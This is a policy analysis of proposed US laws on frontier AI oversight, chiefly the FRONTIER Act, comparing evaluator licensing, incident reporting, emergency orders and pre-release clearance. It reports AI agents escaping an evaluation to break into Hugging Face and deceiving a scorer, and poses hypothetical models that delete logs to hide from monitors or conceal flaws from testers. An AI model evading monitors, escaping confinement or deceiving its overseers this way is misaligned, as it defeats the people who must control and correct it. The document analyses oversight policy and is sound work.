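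Random assignment is harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat, auditors could use the same equipment at hundreds of plants. The United States has a handful of frontier developers, each with its own systems, and evaluators who specialise in different risks. A random draw could send Apollo to look for biological dangers, which are outside its field, and waste everyone's time. A public body could instead choose among the evaluators qualified for each job and rotate them every few years, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

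Repeat checks carry over least well from pollution auditing to AI. A second auditor can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit. No instrument measures whether training encouraged subversion, and two honest evaluators might disagree about it. Developers could at least preserve checkpoints and records so that a second team could repeat part of the work. This would catch invented results but might not catch easy tests or softened wording, which seem the likelier temptations for researchers who care about their reputations.

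Gujarat's old system also failed more crudely than AI evaluation has. Nobody has shown that METR or Apollo falsified a result, and both have published findings that embarrassed developers. The experiment is a warning about what could happen once evaluation becomes a routine commercial service and companies can look for an evaluator who will give them a favorable report.

The dismissal of outside evaluators needs its own rule. Listed companies in the United States must disclose when they change auditors, and Congress could similarly require AI developers to disclose when they change evaluators, with a statement from the departing evaluator. Developers could still end an arrangement they disliked.

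### The shortage of evaluators

Few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues want embedded teams to cover at least three areas: the monitoring of internal agents, the controls that confine those agents, and the alignment of the models. Placing a six-person team for each area at five developers would take 90 people, not counting teams for biological risks or the protection of model weights. METR and Apollo have placed teams totalling 12 people at Anthropic and OpenAI.

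Qualified evaluators are hard to hire. To judge whether a training method will still work on next year's models, an evaluator needs roughly the skills of a senior alignment researcher, and AI companies want to hire those researchers too. Rules that protect evaluators' independence make recruitment harder. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before joining a bank they have inspected. A similar rule for AI evaluators would deter some of the best candidates, and a ban on anyone who had ever worked for a developer would exclude much of the field.

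Embedded teams may also take people from other useful work, including pre-release testing. METR's move into Anthropic's offices, for example, draws six people from the existing pool of experts. CAISI presumably needs many of the same people for government testing, so a law that expanded embedded teams and government testing at once could drive up salaries before it improved oversight.

Shared expertise would help a little. Apollo argues that an outside organisation can study scheming at several developers and apply what it learns at one to the others, but only if outside assessment becomes normal practice. Standard contracts would save some of the weeks that lawyers now spend on each arrangement. AI agents can read far more records than people can, but the Hugging Face investigators often found their agents unreliable.

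Large consulting firms could expand faster than small research groups, which is presumably part of Accenture's appeal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Even a large team could spend four months inside a company and get the same uninformative low numbers that Apollo got from Astra in three days if it did not understand evaluation awareness.

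Congress should account for the shortage of expert evaluators when writing any requirement. If every frontier developer had to host a full team next year, some would get experts and others would get whoever was available, but all would receive the same certificate. A law could start with the developers that have the most capable internal models and with monitoring, where METR's pilot showed that one person can find real faults in three weeks.

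## How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and give licensed evaluators access. It would also let the Commerce Department stop a model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan developed the bill from part of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, after seven weeks of comments from outside groups, according to *What They're Saying*, from Trahan's office. They introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

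The July text, which is on Trahan's House website, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules, receive reports and license evaluators. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model. Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte, so the July text is still the only version with sponsors from both parties.

### Who the bill covers

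The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework, hire an auditor every year, register with the government |
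| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed evaluator for continuous assessment |

Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, in a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The spending tests are mainly what limit the bill to those companies, because the lowest tier has no financial minimum.

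The revenue tests leave a gap, however. A company that spent $10 billion on training and sold nothing would be in the lowest tier and would not have to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor. A company can also become very valuable while telling the public very little. Safe Superintelligence, a research startup, was worth $32 billion and had about 320 words on its website, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

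#### A model that just crosses the line

Engineers usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, and working out how to correct it takes about four more.

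Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 1.6 × 10¹³ = 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the bill's threshold of 10²⁶. With 17 trillion tokens, it takes about 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the model's maker becomes a frontier developer. The bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning would put the smaller training run over the threshold, at 1.01 × 10²⁶.

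Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If the model used 100 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, training it on 17 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Two models of the same total size, trained on the same data, can therefore fall on different sides of the threshold.

#### Is computation a good threshold?

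Critics of computation thresholds point out that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then two years after the bill passed, a developer could match a model at the bill's original threshold with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and have no duties under the bill. The Under Secretary would have to consider such improvements when reviewing the threshold but could only raise it, so lowering it would take another act of Congress.

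A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The bill does not clearly count the larger model's computation towards the smaller one's total, so a capable copy could escape the duties that apply to the original. But when a developer modifies an existing model, the total does include the original training run, so a startup that spent a few days fine-tuning somebody else's open model might become a frontier developer.

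The main argument for a threshold based on computation is that a company knows how much it is using before it finishes training. Computation is also harder to hide than a model's abilities, so it is a reasonable way to decide which companies to cover first. However, the power to change the threshold should include both raising and lowering it.

### What counts as a catastrophe or an incident

The bill keeps the June draft's thresholds for catastrophic risk, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of these things:

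- It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule could exclude some very large losses. If AI agents stole $2 million from each of 600 businesses, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were 600 separate incidents. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

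Developers would have to report critical safety incidents, which the bill divides into four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model.
4. A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

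*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the four do not require any harm. This is one of the bill's better features, since a regulator told only about disasters would find out too late to prevent them.

#### Would an escape from a test count?

The fourth category has an exception for "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". Without such an exception, developers would have to file a report every time a model lied in a test that Apollo Research had designed to elicit lying. But the attack on Hugging Face also started in an evaluation, so the exception might seem to cover it. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan shortens the phrase to "outside a designed evaluation", which sounds much broader.

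The bill's wording is narrower, because "such behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception would not cover deception of OpenAI during that test. More importantly, the exception applies only to the fourth category. A loss of control must be reported even if it happens during a test, and agents breaking into another company without OpenAI's knowledge should qualify as one. OpenAI would have had a better case that the incident fell outside the fourth category altogether, since most of the agents' deception targeted a scorer.

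The bigger problem is that the bill does not define loss of control. A company could claim it never lost control of agents it could have switched off at any time. The definition also affects when a report is due. In early July, OpenAI's investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and OpenAI had made repairs by 7 July. If that was a loss of control, the 72-hour deadline would have expired by 10 July, a day before agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems. If the loss of control began only with the break-in, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report what it discovered on 20 July. In that case the law would have changed little, because OpenAI went public on 21 July anyway.

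The sponsors probably meant to cover such escapes. When they introduced the bill, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Another cosponsor, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to go further and add language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. The July bill's list of what a frontier AI framework must cover mentions the security of model weights but not the confinement of agents. The Under Secretary could presumably add this by regulation.

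### Safety plans, audits and reports

A large frontier developer would have to publish its framework within a year of the bill's enactment and then follow it. The framework would set out the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests for them, and how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. A developer that violated its own framework would break federal law. A developer could weaken its framework, but would have to publish its reasons for any significant change within 30 days.

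Every year, an outside auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework. The auditor would have access to any records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days.

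The bill sets different reporting rules for public and private use of a model. When releasing a new model, all frontier developers would publish a report on its uses, limits and risk assessments. A developer that shared a model confidentially with a few partners for security reasons, roughly as Anthropic did with Mythos, could give the report to the Under Secretary first and publish it later. For models in internal use, large developers would normally send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks every three months.

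Incident reports would have much shorter deadlines. A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

#### Whistleblowers

The Under Secretary would have to set up a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a critical safety incident. Employees could use it too, although Americans for Responsible Innovation criticizes the bill, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

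That channel is a poor substitute for a whistleblower clause. If an engineer knew that the company had lied to its auditor, the lie would be a violation but might not count as a critical safety incident. The Under Secretary would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review one from the public. The bill also wouldn't stop the company from firing the engineer. ARI's criticism is serious because employees are often the only people who know what a developer has left out of its reports. Congress could fix the problem by adding a one-page whistleblower clause.

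### Licensed evaluators

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses. The IVO would judge whether a company's plan and other safeguards are good enough for both internal use and public release, while the yearly auditor would check whether the company follows its plan.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, methods, staff qualifications and how it would keep up with the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate. An IVO could hire specialists for part of the work but would remain responsible for all of it. A large consulting firm could therefore hold a licence and pay a group like Apollo to test for scheming.

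The IVO would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

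The main threat to a careless IVO would be losing its licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if a model that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give IVOs a good reason to document the problems they find. Lawsuits would be a much weaker threat, because a victim of a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

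Andrew Freedman, chief executive of the group Fathom, argued in a statement of support collected by Rep. Lori Trahan's office that technology changes too fast for fixed rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up. Competition could produce better tests, but it could also produce tests that are easier to pass, because each IVO would propose its own methods and developers would choose among the IVOs.

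#### Benefits against risks

The standard that IVOs would apply is hard to defend as written. They would deem a model's safeguards acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, weighing each by its size and likelihood.

A model with expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is $100 billion. A safeguard costing $1 billion that cut the chance to 0.5% would reduce the expected loss by $50 billion, but the standard would not require it because the model passes without it. The standard also lets the developer of a more valuable model impose more danger on people who might get none of the benefits.

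Supporters could fairly reply that every safety regulator accepts some risk in return for benefits, and that a zero-risk standard would ban all frontier models. Congress could keep the comparison of risks and benefits and also require any safeguard that is worth more than it costs. That requirement would address the $1 billion example, but it would not make the numbers easier to estimate. If the chance of the catastrophe were 3%, the expected loss would be $300 billion and the model should fail, but nobody can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% one.

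### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could cover all use of the model or only certain users and purposes. It would also apply to modified versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer could not avoid it by making a slightly different copy. It would not stop outsiders who had already downloaded the weights from using them.

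Orders would come in two stages. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts.

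The word "imminent" restricts this power less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present chance of a disaster that is years away. A Secretary who thought a model might someday help someone build a biological weapon could argue that the test was already met. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by requiring that the harm itself be close.

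Developers could ask for a hearing on an order, at which the Secretary would have to disclose the information behind it and show that adequate evidence supported it, but the Secretary or someone the Secretary chose would decide the outcome. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. If the Secretary let a provisional order expire, a company could lose 45 days to its rivals without a judge ever examining the evidence.

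The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could sue to stop any other restriction imposed for that reason. Companies could use this right to challenge unpublished approval decisions like those reported in 2026, though an administration might get around it by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

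### A deceptive model, day by day

Suppose the bill and all its regulations are in force, and a very large developer uses a new model internally to write code. An engineer discovers that the model has access to a server holding its own weights and has been deleting log entries to hide this from the company's monitors. Nobody was testing the model for deception, and the company concludes that the model's behavior materially increases catastrophic risk, so this is a critical safety incident of the fourth kind.

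The table follows the deadlines from the day of the discovery, assuming that the IVO investigates quickly and the Secretary acts the day after receiving its referral.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred |
| 3 | Its report to the Under Secretary is due |
| 5 | The IVO decides that its last favourable assessment no longer holds and that the risk is imminent |
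| 8 | The IVO's referral to the Secretary is due |
| 9 | The Secretary serves a provisional order that suspends the model's internal use at once |
| 12 | The IVO's supplemental report is due, and Congress must have a copy of the order |
| 19 | The developer's reply to the IVO and its request for a hearing are due |
| 26 | The IVO's opinion on the developer's reply is due |
| 33 | The developer must send the reply and the opinion to the Under Secretary |
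| 49 | The Secretary must decide the outcome of the hearing, and issues a final order the same day |
| 54 | The provisional order would have expired without a final order |
| 139 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

The government could stop the model nine days after the discovery, which is fast for a regulator. The developer would have to wait until day 49 for ordinary court review. If it asked for a hearing on day 10, however, the Secretary would have to decide by day 40, so a developer that wants to reach court soon has a reason to ask immediately.

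A developer that hides an incident could be fined up to $1 million for each day that its report is late. If it ignored an emergency order, the maximum would be $10 million a day. For comparison, the smallest developer in the top tier spends $10 billion on AI over 36 months, or about $3.3 billion a year.

| | Missing incident report | Breach of an emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine for 90 days | $90 million | $900 million |
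| Maximum fine for a year | $365 million | $3.65 billion |
| Share of a year's AI spending, at $10 billion over 36 months | 11% | 110% |
| Share of a year's AI spending, at $100 billion over 36 months | 1.1% | 11% |

The fine for failing to report an incident is small for the largest companies. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, a three-month delay cost $400 million, so a company that expected a report to cause such a delay could save money by paying the $90 million fine instead. A company that hid an incident would probably also break its own framework, so a prosecutor could add fines for other violations. The attorney general could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

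Violating an emergency order would carry larger fines, and anyone who wilfully broke the order or directed others to do so could go to prison for up to ten years. The threat of prison may deter executives more than a fine that the company pays.

In the example, the developer discovered the deception on its own. A company with poor monitoring might never learn enough to start the 72-hour reporting period, and the fine for a missing report would then not apply. The yearly audit and the IVO are partly meant to find such failures.

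If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the main regulations, and large developers would have until March 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. Very large developers would have a year after the first suitable IVO licence was issued to hire an evaluator. The emergency power and the duty to publish a report with each new model would take effect immediately. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

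### The November revisions

Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place. The July bill would displace state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Both versions rely on private evaluators and lack binding federal safety standards.

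The revisions also address four weaknesses in the July text, though how well would depend on the wording of the new clauses.

| Subject | July text | Why it needed revision |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of evaluators | Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO of its choice | A developer can look for a lenient one |
| Corrective orders | The IVO recommends fixes, and the developer explains what it will do | Nobody can order a fix unless the risk is imminent |
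| Near misses | Developers report four kinds of critical safety incident | Failed attempts may go unreported |
| Office of AI Security | The Secretary of Commerce appoints an Under Secretary | The official has no office, staff or budget in the bill |

Assigning evaluators would address part of the problem seen in Gujarat, where companies both chose and paid their pollution auditors. The payment problem would remain if developers still paid their IVOs directly.

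Corrective orders would fill the largest gap in the July bill's powers. In the example, an IVO might have found that the developer's monitoring was inadequate but that no catastrophe was near. The developer could have disagreed in its reply, and the IVO could have recorded that the reply was inadequate. The government could then only have done nothing or claimed an emergency. If officials could order repairs, they could require better monitoring while the company kept using the model, and they would have less reason to stretch the meaning of "imminent". The lack of binding standards would also matter less, because officials could decide what was inadequate one company at a time, though companies would understandably want to know in advance what officials would accept.

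Near misses are useful to report because they are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. In May, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through its network restrictions. It probably did not cause a critical safety incident as the July bill defines one, but a report on it could have warned the government, and perhaps other developers, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents run millions of times and try many things that fail, so a rule without a sensible threshold would overwhelm a small office with trivial reports.

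The July bill gives little detail about the office itself. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong commentary, notes that the Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, unlike every other under secretary in the department. The June draft had given CAISI's director broadly the same responsibilities, but the July bill never mentions CAISI. CAISI already has testers and agreements with the main developers, so an Office of AI Security that started from nothing would compete with it for scarce experts. The July bill also authorises no money for the work beyond fees to cover the cost of registration. The office would need enough people to read an incident report within days and judge whether a model should be stopped.

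## Competing federal proposals

Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would write its own safety plan, private evaluators would judge it, and the Commerce Department could stop a model in an emergency. Rival proposals assign some of these roles to others. Most are also less finished, so comparing them means setting the legal text of one plan beside a press release or an aide's description of another.

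Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has written a full bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Anthropic was circulating its own draft to lawmakers when Politico published it on 16 October 2026. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June, seven weeks before it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework of six principles on 7 October. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking comments on the text.

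The terms of the plan that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating are the hardest to establish, because they come from unnamed aides and a lobbyist. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. Four days later, the negotiators had published no text, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On 7 October, Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) still described Thune as working on an AI bill. The Senate terms discussed here date from mid-September, and the negotiators may have changed them since.

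### Who writes the safety standard

Cantwell would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, write measurable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Open models would get specialised standards. The SAFE AI Act would also have the government set standards.

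*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sorting models into hazard levels, much as health officials sort laboratories by the danger of the germs they handle. Each level would have its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish the levels.

Six months looks optimistic for writing the standards. A biosafety officer usually knows which organisms a lab is storing, but a developer may not know everything a model can do, and the model may hide some of its capabilities. NIST could specify how to protect model weights far more easily than how to show that a model isn't scheming, so its first standards would probably cover security well and loss of control poorly.

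The Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would not list safety measures in advance. It would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a company for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

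American courts have a lot of practice with the word "reasonable". One well-known test comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. In its modern form, a company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, B was $400 million and P × L was $1 billion, so releasing the model without the extra three months of safety work would be careless. If the work reduced the chance of an accident by only a tenth as much, P × L would be $100 million and the developer could go ahead.

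Nobody has reported that the senators would use this formula, but a test that weighs each precaution separately would avoid a flaw in the FRONTIER Act. The act compares a model's total benefits with its total risks, so a developer could skip a cheap safeguard if the model is valuable enough. A duty of care has a different weakness, which is that a developer could take every precaution known to work and still produce a dangerous model, since Hobbhahn told senators that no reliable technical solution to deception exists. The law would then need some way to stop the model even though its developer had done nothing wrong.

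OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would leave safety plans to developers, as the state laws do, and have CAISI write standards for the outsiders who assess them. Warner's bill is the least demanding on this point. It would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST to identify capabilities that pose a serious risk and write best practices on matters such as cybersecurity and untrustworthy employees. Nothing in the board's duties would make the practices binding.

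Five federal officials would choose board members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies. Members could not vote on decisions that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. If the board read that rule strictly, its industry experts might have to abstain from the most important votes, such as those defining dangerous capability, because those decisions affect every developer.

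### Who runs the tests

In September, the main dispute in the Senate talks was over testing. Klobuchar said that any agreement had to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models, according to Stan. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, favoured a role for "independent judges", Roll Call reported.

Cantwell would use both government and independent testers. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while a private group might know more about agents that deceive their operators. That division makes sense because Apollo Research and METR have spent years studying deception and autonomy, but a private tester can't easily check a model's answers against classified weapons data.

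Warner's proposal would require developers to give the National Security Agency's (NSA) AI security centre access to a model at least 21 days before release, including its weights and the software needed to run it. The NSA has skilled hackers and secure buildings, so it is a reasonable place to test for cyber risks. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so its interest in powerful hacking models goes beyond making them safe.

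The more original part of Warner's bill is a test-bed where operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that write their software, could try a new model against their own systems before its public release. A water utility, for example, might discover before the release that the model can get through its login page. The bill subsidises access, but three weeks is a short time for utilities that can barely monitor their networks now. The drafting also needs work, because the bill directs the NSA to draw on computing resources from President Biden's order on AI safety, which is no longer in force.

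Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would test models before release, and private assessors certified by CAISI would make periodic visits. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, questions the use of private assessors. It argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. The shortage of evaluators supports that argument, though a government team would have to recruit from the same small pool.

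*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put federal examiners inside AI companies, with full access to facilities and models. A developer could not dismiss them after a bad report, an advantage over the evaluators now working at Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation. The framework would limit the examiners to national security and keep them out of business decisions and content moderation.

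### What triggers government action

The FRONTIER Act identifies the models it covers by training computation, while Warner's bill identifies them by ability. His bill covers any model that shows "high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy, or public health or safety, or that could be modified to do so. This definition would cover a small model that learned dangerous skills from a larger one. But developers would struggle to know in advance whether the law applied, because almost any good coding model could get better at hacking with extra training. The bill would let developers contest the need to register a model, and they would probably do so often.

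The "kill switch" bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to his office. As computing gets cheaper, a developer can do more of it before reaching the $100 million threshold. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. At $1 an hour it buys twice as many, so a developer could train a much stronger model that the bill wouldn't cover.

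The plans also cover different dangers. Cruz said the Senate talks were about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. A law confined to those threats would not have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Cantwell's framework includes agents that escape from testing and would have developers report "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model improves itself or other models without human instruction.

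Most of the proposed duties begin when a model is released, which leaves a gap for unreleased models. Warner's access rule applies when a developer puts a model on the market, so it would not have given the NSA access to the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Incident reports to Warner's proposed public database would be voluntary. OpenAI's blueprint would require incident reports for "deployed models", and a company could argue that this excludes unreleased research models. The blueprint's periodic assessments would cover more, since they include internal use and the company's monitoring. The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier than any of these measures if it keeps its limit on the pace of development.

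### Clearance before release or a power to stop

Senator Maria Cantwell is the clearest supporter of requiring approval before release. Under her framework, developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the federal standards. The framework does not specify penalties, but a committee aide said they could be civil or criminal.

Maloy wants companies to show that "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, which could mean getting clearance or just having test results on file. The press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), is more specific about emergencies, in which the government would have authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This standard is stricter about timing than the FRONTIER Act's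 definition of imminent risk, which could cover a disaster years away, but it may be looser about severity, because a danger can be serious without being catastrophic.

OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to test the most capable models before release and recommend fixes, but the developer would not need CAISI's approval to go ahead. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, so ignoring a warning could be embarrassing and might help someone who later sued. If CAISI missed its legal deadline for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

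The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement can only work as well as CAISI's capacity allows. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and CAISI had one team that needed 30 days per model, the team could test only 12 of the 20 models, and the developers could eventually release the other eight untested. OpenAI partly anticipates this, since it wants Congress to fund CAISI first and add the requirement only when CAISI is ready. That order is sensible, but it would let Congress delay the requirement indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

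Much of the disagreement about clearance is over what should happen if the deadline passes without a decision. Cantwell's framework would make the model wait, while OpenAI's blueprint would allow its release. In the example of the two developers, a three-month delay cost society $60 million, or about $20 million a month. Waiting another month for a test is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 1 in 5,000. That could easily be the case for a model with new and poorly understood abilities, but not for a minor update. The calculation leaves out losses to patients or businesses during the wait, which could be much more than $20 million for a very useful model. A law could let minor updates go ahead when the deadline passes but make new frontier models wait.

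Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to their models for testing, but they would be free to ignore the security guidance it sent them afterward. If a company released a model without giving access, the attorney general would notify it that it had seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. After that, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, or $36.5 million over a year. For the developer in the example, holding back a finished model for 21 days would cost about $93 million, so the minimum fine would not be enough to deter it, though a court could set a higher one.

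Under the Senate terms, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. In certain emergencies, Lieu's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of models already in use, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports. A company that refused could be fined up to $20 million a day.

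Anthropic's draft would require the government to show a judge that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This requirement would give companies strong protection against an administration that wanted to punish them. Safety officials would find it hard to meet, though, because the developer holds most of the evidence and it is difficult to prove that a disaster is imminent before anyone has used the model.

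Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. That would be true if the draft displaced powers that officials already use without a judge's approval, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department reportedly applied to Anthropic's own models in June. Anthropic therefore stands to benefit from a rule that requires officials to get that approval, even if there are also good arguments for the rule.

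Proposals for clearance are older than the current bills. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote a model law with permits, monitoring of AI hardware and emergency powers under a new federal agency. Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through it in detail. That December, senators including Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks, but it expired with that Congress a few weeks later. Hawley and Blumenthal revived part of the idea in 2025 with a bill that would require developers to give the government information about a system before deploying it, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) explains. They were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September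 2026, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

### One disputed model under three plans

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June. On 10 May, outside testers call the model unsafe and report that it hid a security flaw from them in 30 of 1,000 runs. The developer replies that the runs were artificial and wants to go ahead.

Under Cantwell's framework, an independent auditor decides whether the model passes by comparing it with NIST's standards. If a standard allows concealment in at most 1% of runs, the model fails with a rate of 3%, and the developer's complaint about artificial tests becomes a dispute over the quality of the standard. If NIST has not written a standard for deception, the auditor may have to pass the model regardless of what the testers think. The framework sets no deadline and describes no appeal, so the developer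 would probably retrain the model, ask for another audit, and miss its June date.

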